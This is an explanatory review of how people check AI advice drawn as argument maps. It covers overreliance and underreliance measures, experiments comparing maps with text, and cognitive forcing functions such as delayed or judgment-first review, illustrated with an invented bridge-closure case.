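# Cognitive forcing and weakest-link highlighting in argument maps of AI advice

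## What is an argument map, and what can go wrong when a reviewer reads one?

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning in which boxes hold statements and lines show which statements support or oppose others. Legal scholars and logic teachers have used such diagrams for more than a century, mostly to analyze other people's written arguments. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now map their own advice. Instead of several paragraphs of prose, the reviewer (the person who must decide whether to act on the advice) sees a conclusion with its reasons laid out beneath it.

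An argument map shows each step of the reasoning so that the reviewer can question it. But a busy reviewer may take a tidy diagram as a sign of good reasoning. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a graph may make a language model's flawed reasoning look more credible than it is, though their experiment gave opposite results for verbal and visual puzzles.

### The parts of a map

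A small invented case shows the notation. An AI advises a city to close an old bridge to lorries, and its map looks like this:

- The city should close the old bridge to lorries.
  - Line A (needs all three premises)
    - A1: The crack survey is accurate. (0.95)
    - A2: The cracks will reach the safety limit within two years. (0.9)
    - A3: Repairs cannot finish before then. (0.6)
  - Line B (needs both premises)
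    - B1: A bypass opens by spring. (0.7)
    - B2: Diverting lorries costs less than weekly inspections. (0.5)

The statement at the top is the conclusion. The five numbered statements are premises, which are statements offered in support of another. The step from premises to the statement they support is a link. The figure after each premise is the probability that it is true.

A1, A2 and A3 are joint premises, which textbooks call "linked" premises or "co-premises". This means they support closure only together. If repairs can finish in time, an accurate survey and a correct forecast no longer give the city a reason to keep lorries out. Lines A and B are separate lines of support, and either would justify closure if all its premises held. A reviewer who refutes B2 therefore defeats line B but not line A.

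Telling joint premises from separate lines takes judgment. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in a chapter of Blair's *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021), teach students to ask whether the conclusion could still follow if one premise were missing or false. A mistake changes how strong the case looks. Someone who gave A1, A2 and A3 a separate line each would make one argument with three points of failure look like three arguments.

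Arguments also depend on unstated premises. Reasoning Lab, which publishes tutorials on mapping, calls these hidden premises and considers finding them one of the hardest parts of mapping. Davies and his co-authors offer two rules of thumb. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every term in the conclusion must appear in a premise. Line A fails because none of its premises mentions lorries. It needs something like "a bridge with cracks past the safety limit cannot safely carry lorries", which is plausible, though a structural engineer might want to qualify it. Under the "Holding Hands Rule", any term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. "Weekly inspections" appears only in B2, which reveals a further assumption that the city will have to inspect the bridge every week if lorries keep using it. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*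 (Reed, Walton and Macagno, 2007) describes software that draws such additions in grey boxes with dashed edges, so that readers can tell them from what the arguer wrote.

Opposing links carry objections, which can attack either a statement or a link. "A second survey found half as many cracks" attacks the statement A1. "Lorries could cross one at a time" attacks the link between line A and the conclusion, because someone could accept all three premises and still deny that closure follows. Reed and colleagues illustrate an attack on a link with an object that looks red under a red lamp. The object may still be red, but looking red is no longer good evidence that it is.

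### From evidence charts to language models

Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop, printed a small tree of premises under an "ultimate conclusion" in the 1830s. In 1913, the American law professor John Henry Wigmore made diagrams into a working method for lawyers sorting the evidence in a trial. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of a chart for a murder case in which the prosecution had to show that the accused, Umilian, wanted revenge. Squares stand for testimony and circles for most other facts. The victim had written to a priest falsely accusing Umilian of planning bigamy, which supports the motive. The wedding went ahead anyway, which weakens that support, but the two men then stayed in daily contact, which restores it.

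Wigmore claimed only that a chart could show how a person reasons from the evidence to a belief, not what that person ought to believe. A map of AI advice has the same limit. It is also harder to use, because the reviewer reads a chart that something else drew, whereas Wigmore's lawyer charted her own thinking.

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called whatever justifies the step from evidence to claim the "warrant". For example, the law on nationality is the warrant for concluding that a man born in Bermuda is presumably British. Toulmin's scheme also includes the backing for a warrant, qualifiers such as "presumably", and exceptions. Earlier textbook diagrams showed the step from evidence to claim only as an arrow. Writing out the warrant lets a reader check that step too.

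Teaching software followed in the 1990s and let students write and edit full sentences inside the boxes. Van Gelder developed Rationale, one of the main programs. Davies and colleagues report that intensive courses with such software raise critical-thinking scores by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the usual gain from a critical-thinking course. Those students practised building maps, whereas a reviewer receives a finished one, so the teaching results are weak evidence about reviewing AI advice.

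In *Graphionale*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 builds the map from a question and an answer that the system gives it. The model writes premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion in boxes, and joins them with supporting and opposing links. It then shortens the text in each box to a few words, such as a time, an action and a place. Readers can see the full sentence by holding the pointer over the box. The model starts with the answer, and it also drew maps for wrong answers when Wang and colleagues asked for them. A map therefore gives reasons for an answer, but may not show how the model reached it.

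In other systems, people do more of the work. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) lets users change the score on any argument or add supporting or opposing arguments. In *GroundWork* (2026), a person and a language model work together to build a Toulmin-style graph from a collection of documents. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that splits a model's reasoning text into a tree users can edit, and tests it with 16 people. Hippo is related to argument maps but is not one, because its branches are topics and subtopics.

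### Four ways a map can be wrong

The simplest fault is a false premise. If the survey crew misread the cracks, A1 is false and line A fails. In a bad inference, the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true, for example because lorries could safely cross one at a time. A missing premise is harder to see because it has no box. Line B depends on the bypass being strong enough for lorries, but the map doesn't include that premise.

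A source counted twice is even harder to spot. Suppose the crack forecast in A2 and the inspection price in B2 both come from one consultant's report. Lines A and B then look like two separate reasons for closure, but errors in that report could undermine both. Reed and colleagues note that pieces of evidence can depend on one another in this way. A plain tree of boxes doesn't show this dependence.

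Wang and colleagues counted faults in 60 maps that GPT-5.4 had drawn for wrong answers to logic and picture puzzles. Half reached a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false evidence, and 17% left out evidence that mattered; some maps had more than one fault. The 120 maps of right answers had almost none of these faults. Across all 180 maps, the coders found only five structural problems, all of them too many lines, so the wrong maps were about as neat as the right ones. The study examined maps of AI reasoning directly, but each puzzle had one correct answer, so the percentages are a weak guide to how often a map of advice to a city would go wrong.

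Software can catch some defects without human help. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) separate the properties that a program can check exactly from those that need judgment. A program can find a box with no links, or a circle in which a statement ends up supporting itself. It cannot determine whether the premises support the conclusion. Of the four faults in the bridge map, a program might catch the double-counted source if the map records where each premise came from. The reviewer has to find the others.

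### What acceptance does and does not reveal

A reviewer who clicks "accept" may have checked all five premises, already believed the bridge should be closed, or glanced at the diagram and found it impressive. We can't tell which from the click. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the same point more generally, that agreement with an AI does not show how its advice influenced anyone. Reviewers who already agreed may even check less. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

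Researchers therefore compare what the reviewer did with whether the advice was right.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
| Reviewer rejects | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is the act of accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is the act of rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is an action and not a feeling, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure it.

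The rates use different denominators. Wang and colleagues divide the wrong advice that people followed by all the wrong advice they saw, and the right advice that people rejected by all the right advice they saw. Take four imaginary reviewers who each judge 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| Reviewer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80 |
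| Rejects everything | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 |
| Rejects one in four at random | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 65 |
| Checks, imperfectly | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 86 |

The reviewer who rejects everything never overrelies on the AI, but the city gains nothing from asking it for advice. For the three reviewers who never look at the reasoning, the overreliance and underreliance rates add up to 100%. This is because someone who accepts a fixed share *p* of all advice, whatever its quality, will on average have an overreliance rate of *p* and an underreliance rate of 1 − *p*. Only a reviewer who can tell good advice from bad gets the sum below 100%. An experiment that reports only a fall in overreliance may just have made people reject more advice, good as well as bad.

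Studies define overreliance differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person starts with the correct answer and gives it up for wrong advice. Using the same narrow definition, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that question-answering teams gave up a correct answer for wrong AI advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice. Wang and colleagues count a person who starts out wrong and then follows wrong advice as overreliant, but the narrower definition excludes that case.

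A false alarm is a report of an error in sound reasoning. False alarms often lead to underreliance, but the two are distinct, because a reviewer might wrongly report an error in A1 and still accept closure because of line B. A reviewer can also miss a real fault in line B when the advice is right anyway because line A holds. Counting only decisions to accept or reject the advice would miss both mistakes. Bąba and Chudziak measured false alarms directly, on maps, although their reviewer was a language model. It objected to 11 of 112 correct argument graphs and changed its verdict on about 6% of them when shown the same graph again. It raised more false alarms on graphs with exceptions, where it sometimes read a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. Rates for human reviewers may be quite different.

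### Getting the reviewer to check

Most research on reliance has used predictions, short answers or conversation, so applying it to argument maps is extrapolation. It does suggest that people without help are poor at telling an AI's good arguments from its bad ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot. Without feedback on their answers, people gave in to a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and to a consistently right one 38% of the time. The researchers consider this gap small enough to treat the two as equally persuasive.

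People who score low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, are more likely to overrely on AI advice, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, those who scored high were best at resisting persuasion, though a stubborn person also resists good advice. The trait matters for design because an interface that requires more thought may mainly help people who would have thought hard anyway.

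Five interventions are meant to get reviewers to check a map before they accept it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by keeping the "accept" button locked until the reviewer has answered a question about A3. In judgment-first review, the reviewer records her own answer about the bridge before she sees the AI's. Per-link confidence marks each link with a number or colour to show how likely that step is to be sound. A sensitivity display shows how much the conclusion changes when a premise changes, so the reviewer can find the load-bearing premise, whose failure would overturn or greatly weaken the conclusion. A counter-map is a second map beside the AI's that argues for the opposite conclusion, here that the city should keep the bridge open to lorries.

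## Does drawing AI reasoning as a map help people catch its errors?

All five interventions add something to an existing map, so it helps to know first what a map does by itself. Few researchers have tested whether people catch more errors when AI reasoning is shown as boxes and lines instead of text. Two experiments did, and only one of them used argument maps in the strict sense. Most of the other evidence comes from AI reasoning shown as text, so it may not fully apply to maps.

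### An argument map against the same reasoning in text

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment that used argument maps. They first showed a rough version of the map to ten people at their own institution, who complained that boxes full of sentences felt like rereading the text and that there were too many boxes and confusing lines. The finished version therefore shows only a few words in each box, draws supporting and opposing links in different colours, and lets readers collapse branches.

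The researchers then recruited 223 people online, gave each 15 problems and analysed the answers of the 204 who passed attention checks. About half got verbal problems, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others got visual problems, which meant finding the picture that completes a pattern. Within each group, about half saw the AI's reasoning as a map and the rest saw it as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions gave the same reasons because they came from the same underlying map, but they differed in length as well as format because map readers at first saw only the shortened text.

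Each person answered a problem, saw the AI's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. The reasoning led to the right answer on ten problems and to a wrong one on the other five (one easy, four hard). The table shows how results changed, in percentage points, when people saw a map instead of text. "Error correction" means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. "Good decisions" means accepting right reasoning or rejecting wrong reasoning.

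| | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Underreliance | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Good decisions overall | about +3 | −16.5 |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published regression coefficients, and none of them was statistically significant.

The map helped on verbal problems. If maps made no difference, chance would produce gaps as large as the 14.4 and 12.7 points about once in 25 to 30 experiments, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The evidence for a contrast between verbal and visual problems is much stronger, and the contrast was significant on all four measures. The verbal gain appeared on hard problems, where overreliance fell by 19.9 points and error correction rose by 18.2. Wang and colleagues found no reliable gain on easy problems, but each person saw only one easy problem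 with wrong reasoning, so the experiment could well have missed a moderate benefit.

Good decisions rose much less than overreliance fell, because two thirds of the reasoning was right and had no errors for the map to expose. With a more reliable AI, the map could even cause more bad decisions than it prevents. If the AI erred on 5 problems in 100 and the verbal figures still held, the map would prevent about 0.7 bad acceptances and cause about 2.5 bad rejections, though the second number rests on a difference that may be noise.

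The format with better results got worse ratings. On verbal problems, people who saw maps were less satisfied, found the system less usable and reported more effort than people who saw text, although they took no longer. On visual problems, people who saw maps found them more engaging, helpful and satisfying, but did worse and spent 28 seconds on each problem, compared with 37 for people who saw text. Each participant used only one format, so these ratings compare different people. Still, a city that chose a display based on staff preference might well pick the less effective one.

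The map's benefit on verbal problems also seemed to depend on the reader. The map cut overreliance on these problems by 19.5 points among people who scored high on need for cognition, but made no reliable difference among low scorers. Across both kinds of problem, maps also pushed high scorers further than low scorers towards rejecting correct reasoning, so a map may make some careful readers too suspicious.

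Wang and colleagues suggest that the map failed on visual problems because boxes of text are a poor match for pictures. In a logic puzzle, each box can hold one inference, and a reader can check it against the clues. In a picture puzzle, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes and then look for them in the picture. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves, and so did many of those who had seen only text. Advice about a bridge is mostly verbal, but someone who doubts A1, the premise that the crack survey is accurate, may need to see photographs of the cracks, which a box labeled "survey accurate" doesn't provide.

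The experiment has a more basic limit for anyone designing a review process. Every participant worked out an answer before seeing the map, and the system showed only reasoning, with no explicit recommendation. Wang and colleagues left out recommendations because earlier research suggests that people think more analytically without them. In effect, everyone in the study was doing judgment-first review, so we can't tell what happens when a reviewer who hasn't formed a view opens a map headed by a recommendation such as "The city should close the old bridge to lorries".

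### How much of the gain comes from the diagram?

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a diagram similar to an argument map, in which boxes hold quantities from a school maths problem and lines show the operations that connect them. The researchers gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions each and asked whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the diagram. The gap was wider for naming the faulty step, at 66.1% with text and 85.2% with the diagram.

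However, much of that improvement came without any diagram. Another group read text with three features the diagram also had: a summary of the problem beside it, a fixed colour for each quantity, and buttons that showed one step at a time. They judged 80.6% of solutions correctly and named the faulty step 79.3% of the time. The difference between the diagram and this text was not statistically significant, so a designer could get a good part of the benefit from colours and a summary panel.

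Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% on accuracy, better than the average in any format. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment could barely detect false alarms. Finding the faulty step is the better measure because it is harder to get right by guessing. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time taken, which is very unlikely for three different measures. At least two of those figures are probably copying mistakes, but the separate comparisons between pairs of formats don't depend on them.

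These students also knew their job was to look for errors, whereas a reviewer deciding whether to close a bridge may not be looking for any.

A diagram might help people follow reasoning without helping them judge it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides only suggestive evidence for this. The system sorts the very long working text that some models produce into phases, such as exploring a solution and verifying it, and shows the phases either as coloured blocks or along a timeline. Neither display is an argument map, because both show phases rather than premises. The team had also built a version with boxes and lines, but dropped it after trying it on four experts, most of whom found the other two easier to read.

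Eighteen people then used the blocks, the timeline and the raw text, each on a different problem. They summarized the model's approach somewhat better with either display than with the raw text. The blocks also significantly reduced reported effort, and 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the displays to the raw text. The number who correctly judged whether the model's final answer was right was 17 with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that neither display could have helped more than one additional person judge correctly.

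### Dividing up the reasoning can hide the faulty step

If a map helps because it breaks reasoning into parts, then breaking up text might help too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people recruited in university classes the same problems in six text formats, none of them a graph. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers planted a single error in some of it. The table leaves out the sixth format, a direct answer without worked reasoning, because it is a poor test of whether people can find a faulty step.

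| Format | Noticed an error | Picked the right step | False alarms | Chose it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 of 50 |
| A plan, then its execution (Plan-and-Solve) | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 of 50 |
| A series of smaller questions (Least-to-Most) | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 of 50 |
| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 of 50 |
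| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 of 50 |

Participants noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but their accuracy in locating the error differed. Among those who named a step, 95.5% picked the right one in plain text, compared with 90.5% in Least-to-Most and 57.1% in Plan-and-Solve. But participants reported errors in 20.8% of correct Least-to-Most reasoning, compared with 7.7% of correct plain-text reasoning.

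These percentages are imprecise because they rest on few judgments. The false-alarm rates for plain text and Plan-and-Solve, 7.7% and 19.2%, differ by only three. The gap in finding the faulty step is larger and unlikely to be pure luck, but the researchers planted errors in only six pieces of reasoning for each of these two formats, so one or two awkwardly placed errors could explain much of it. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in Plan-and-Solve could correctly say what kind of error it was, while 10 of the 21 who found it in plain text could. The errors planted in Plan-and-Solve may have been unusually hard to identify.

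The preference for structure is also weaker than it first appears, since Plan-and-Solve beat plain text by only two votes. There was a clearer mismatch between opinion and performance when people were asked which format helped them evaluate a solution critically instead of just accepting it. Sixteen chose Least-to-Most and six chose plain text, but Least-to-Most had the highest rate of false alarms. Participants also often disagreed about which step mattered most.

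Applying this to maps is an extrapolation, but a plausible problem follows. Suppose the bridge map had a box between A2 and the conclusion: "The bridge will be unsafe within two years." If the forecast in A2 is wrong, that box is wrong too. A reviewer might sense the mistake and blame the box where she first noticed it. She would be right to doubt the advice, but the city might then ask an engineer to redo the safety standard when it needs a new forecast. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, the diagram made the faulty step easier to find. Its boxes held numbers in a calculation that a student could redo, whereas nobody can recalculate a claim about road closures that way.

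### Errors that have no box

The best evidence on how often people notice a missing premise comes from reasoning presented as text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. They left some explanations intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

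When Park and colleagues asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, 69.0% caught the contradictions, 66.3% caught the inventions, and only 39.4% caught the omissions. Even 39.4% overstates how many people noticed the omissions, because 15.5% also reported an error in the intact reasoning.

Omissions lowered trust, but not by much. Average trust on a 1-to-7 scale was 3.23 for intact reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing and 2.22 when a detail was invented. Across all three kinds of flaw, people who noticed the error reported average trust of 1.99, while those who missed it reported 3.12, about the same as people who had read intact reasoning. In 27.5% of the omission cases, a person missed the gap and also agreed strongly with the judgment or trusted the system highly, about twice the rate for contradictions or inventions.

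Some of these misses may be reasonable, because people often leave obvious things unsaid and readers fill them in. Most reviewers would supply the missing premise in line A, that a badly cracked bridge cannot safely carry lorries, without noticing. The missing premise in line B, that the bypass can bear the weight of lorries, is more dangerous, because a reviewer who fills it in automatically has assumed what she ought to check.

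How common omissions are seems to depend on the task. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the moral reasoning that six AI models produced, while Wang and colleagues found missing evidence in only 17% of their maps of wrong answers. A logic puzzle gives the model a complete list of clues, but a city deciding whether to close a bridge has no complete list of what matters. The higher figure is therefore more worrying for policy advice, even though it comes from text rather than maps and from a very different subject.

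A map could make omissions easier or harder to notice. Someone trained to apply the Rabbit Rule would spot the gap in line A, but an untrained reader might see three neat boxes and assume nothing is missing. Wang and colleagues' study provides little evidence on this, because they picked their wrong examples to match the mix of faults in their maps, so omissions made up only a small part of what participants saw.

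Asking an AI to find the gaps can produce false alarms. Park and colleagues tested this on their text with prompts that ranged from a general question about errors to a specific request for missing steps. With the general question, the checking model caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the intact reasoning. With the specific request, it caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged half of the intact reasoning. A prompt listing the kinds of error to look for worked best, catching 79% of omissions with no more false alarms than the general question.

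### Can a tidy diagram win trust it hasn't earned?

People who build and use diagrams of AI output have often wanted them to raise trust. In interviews described in *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants (2024)*, people who work with knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them, most often wanted pictures of the data in order "to increase trust in the LLM". Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue that visualization researchers set themselves this goal because they assumed users would be critical of AI, and that many users now need help to be more critical. They mention clinicians who accepted predictions from a medical system with a visual interface when its builders knew that some of the predictions were wrong. This is an anecdote, and we don't know whether the clinicians would have been more careful with a table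 of numbers.

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, observed fourteen practitioners using LinkQ, a system that uses a language model to turn a question into a database query. LinkQ draws the query as a graph so that people can check it before running it. Some of the questions in the study were ones LinkQ tended to get wrong. The researchers warned everyone beforehand that it made mistakes, and the screen also showed warnings.

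The participants who knew such databases well spent a good deal of time on the graph. If the query looked the way they thought it should, they generally believed the answer, even when it was wrong. One said he was certain before the query had run. These experts checked the drawing of the query and treated that as a check of the answer. In the bridge example, a reviewer would be doing the same if they confirmed that A1, A2 and A3 together support closure but never asked whether the survey crew measured the cracks correctly.

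LinkQ's graph shows how the system searched for an answer, not why anyone should believe it, so it is not an argument map. Li and colleagues also had no comparison group without the graph. Participants with little database experience rarely inspected the queries, and 4 of the 14 accepted answers without further checking. Some of the misplaced trust would probably have occurred without the graph.

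Other structured displays may have the same effect. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites the LinkQ study and warns against giving evidence "unearned authority" by drawing it. In the paper's own early trial, five students used a chatbot that showed its evidence in tables, and the researchers saw too much trust there as well. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it is only a hint that organized evidence of any kind can reassure people.

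Wording also affects how often people catch errors. Park and colleagues found that people caught errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was worded neutrally, and 40.5% when it was full of words like "clearly" and "definitely". Shortening a sentence to fit a box in a map can remove its hedges. For example, "The cracks will probably reach the safety limit within about two years" becomes "cracks reach limit in two years", which sounds like a fact. None of these studies tested whether such shortening makes readers less watchful.

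A map may expose a bad inference by showing which premises are supposed to support which conclusion. Alternatively, its neatness may lead readers to think that someone has taken care over the reasoning when nobody has. If the map exposes faults, people should accept less wrong advice without rejecting much more that is right. If its neatness persuades them, they should accept more advice, both right and wrong, so overreliance should rise and underreliance should fall.

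The verbal results of Wang and colleagues fit the first account fairly well. Overreliance fell by 14.4 points while underreliance rose by about 3, so people got better at telling right reasoning from wrong. Some participants also said they lost confidence in the AI as soon as they found one faulty step in a map, which would be unlikely if the map's neatness had persuaded them.

The results on the visual problems are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues think the maps gave people a false sense of understanding, and the higher ratings and shorter reading times support this explanation. But underreliance, or rejecting correct reasoning, rose by 18.6 points, which accounts for most of the fall in good decisions. If the maps had made the AI's reasoning more persuasive, people should have rejected correct reasoning less often. It seems more likely that the maps made the visual problems harder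 to check, and that people mistakenly felt they had understood. That would be a serious fault in the maps, but a different one from persuading people to accept wrong answers.

The case that neat drawings make AI answers more persuasive therefore rests mainly on the LinkQ experts, who may have been in a more typical position than Wang's participants. The experts asked the system a question and got an answer with a plausible drawing attached. Wang's participants had their own answer to check the map against, so someone who had just concluded that the third object comes last had a reason to look hard at any box that put it first. A city official reading about crack surveys and bypass schedules often has no answer of their own, and nobody has yet compared maps with text for people in that position.

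## What are cognitive forcing functions, and how much do they reduce overreliance?

A city official with no view of her own about the bridge has little to check the AI's map against. A cognitive forcing function is a step meant to make her think anyway, such as a delay, a question or a click to reveal the advice. The evidence on such steps comes from food choices, exam questions, psychiatric cases and chatbot conversations, not from argument maps, and it is more mixed than the first experiment suggested.

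### From medical diagnosis to AI advice

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where doctors often miss a diagnosis because they settle on an early guess or put the facts together badly, even when they have the knowledge to get it right. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, call such bias an important source of diagnostic error that is difficult to teach. Training tries to make doctors aware of these biases in advance, while a forcing function acts at the moment of decision. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry described such strategies for clinicians in 2003. A doctor may have to go through a checklist of conditions she might have forgotten, take a diagnostic time-out to reconsider before she commits to a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

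Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing functions to AI advice. They cite medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than training did. Other researchers had already tried delaying an algorithm's advice or asking people to answer first, but Buçinca and her co-authors grouped these steps as cognitive forcing functions and tested three of them in one study.

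Buçinca and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). They think users rarely make the effort to study each AI explanation and reject the faulty ones, although designers usually assume they will. Instead, users form a general rule about how competent the AI is and apply it without examining each case. The mere presence of an explanation can then raise trust. An official who has seen ten sensible maps about other roads may decide that the AI's maps are reliable and accept the eleventh without asking whether repairs really can't finish in time (premise A3).

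Such a rule is often reasonable, because the AI may well be right more often than she is. It fails only when the AI is wrong, but the city wants a reviewer to catch those cases.

A rival explanation of overreliance is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If the problem is habit, designers should interrupt it, but if the problem is effort, they should make checking easier, which a forced delay doesn't do.

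### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues used a task about food because they wanted a decision that ordinary people could make. Participants saw a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would get the first right 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

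A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested four replacements, with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The researchers set it to be right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could find this omission by comparing the AI's list with the photo of the meal, but a reviewer looking for a premise missing from an argument map usually has nothing similar to check the map against.

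The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on screen for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

Two comparison designs showed the advice and explanation at once, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. A third gave participants no AI help.

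The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs outside the main comparison, which left 199. Each person used two designs. Each design had 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong on three of them.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
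|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's pick | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: right ingredient and best replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance on the first choice from 64% to 48% and raised the share of correct picks from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got the same meals right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. For the full decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

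Forcing also did not improve decisions overall, possibly because it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The figures for all meals imply that, in those cases, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages and may be noise. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small loss when it was right would cancel most of the gain when it was wrong. With a more accurate AI, the loss could easily outweigh the gain.

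Someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, which is better than the average for any group in the table. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forcing makes people follow wrong advice less often, but it doesn't show that forcing improves their decisions.

Designers also can't use this result to choose which step to use, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another and the figures above are averages across them. In the on-demand design, people who never clicked didn't see the wrong advice, so some of the fall in overreliance may come from people ignoring the AI rather than examining its recommendations.

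### Who benefited, and who minded?

People in the experiment gave the forcing designs slightly lower average ratings than designs that showed the advice at once. On a five-point scale, trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task no more difficult. Accounts of the experiment nevertheless often stress that people disliked the forcing designs, and *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes this view to Buçinca herself.

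The evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from correlations. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that effective designs are unpopular, but the correlations might also mean that people who are more trusting overrely on the system whatever its design.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score for need for cognition. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

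| | High scorers: advice at once | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: advice at once | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's pick | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Overreliance fell by 20 points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, and only the high scorers' drop was statistically significant. But the two drops are not reliably different in a sample of this size, and low scorers improved almost as much as high scorers at picking the right ingredient. The results for the full decision support the conclusion better, because only high scorers improved significantly on it.

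High scorers also followed wrong advice more often than low scorers to begin with, which seems odd for people who enjoy thinking. One likely reason is that low scorers made more mistakes of their own. When people saw the advice immediately, 38% of low scorers' picks on these meals were wrong in some way the AI hadn't suggested, compared with 16% of high scorers' picks.

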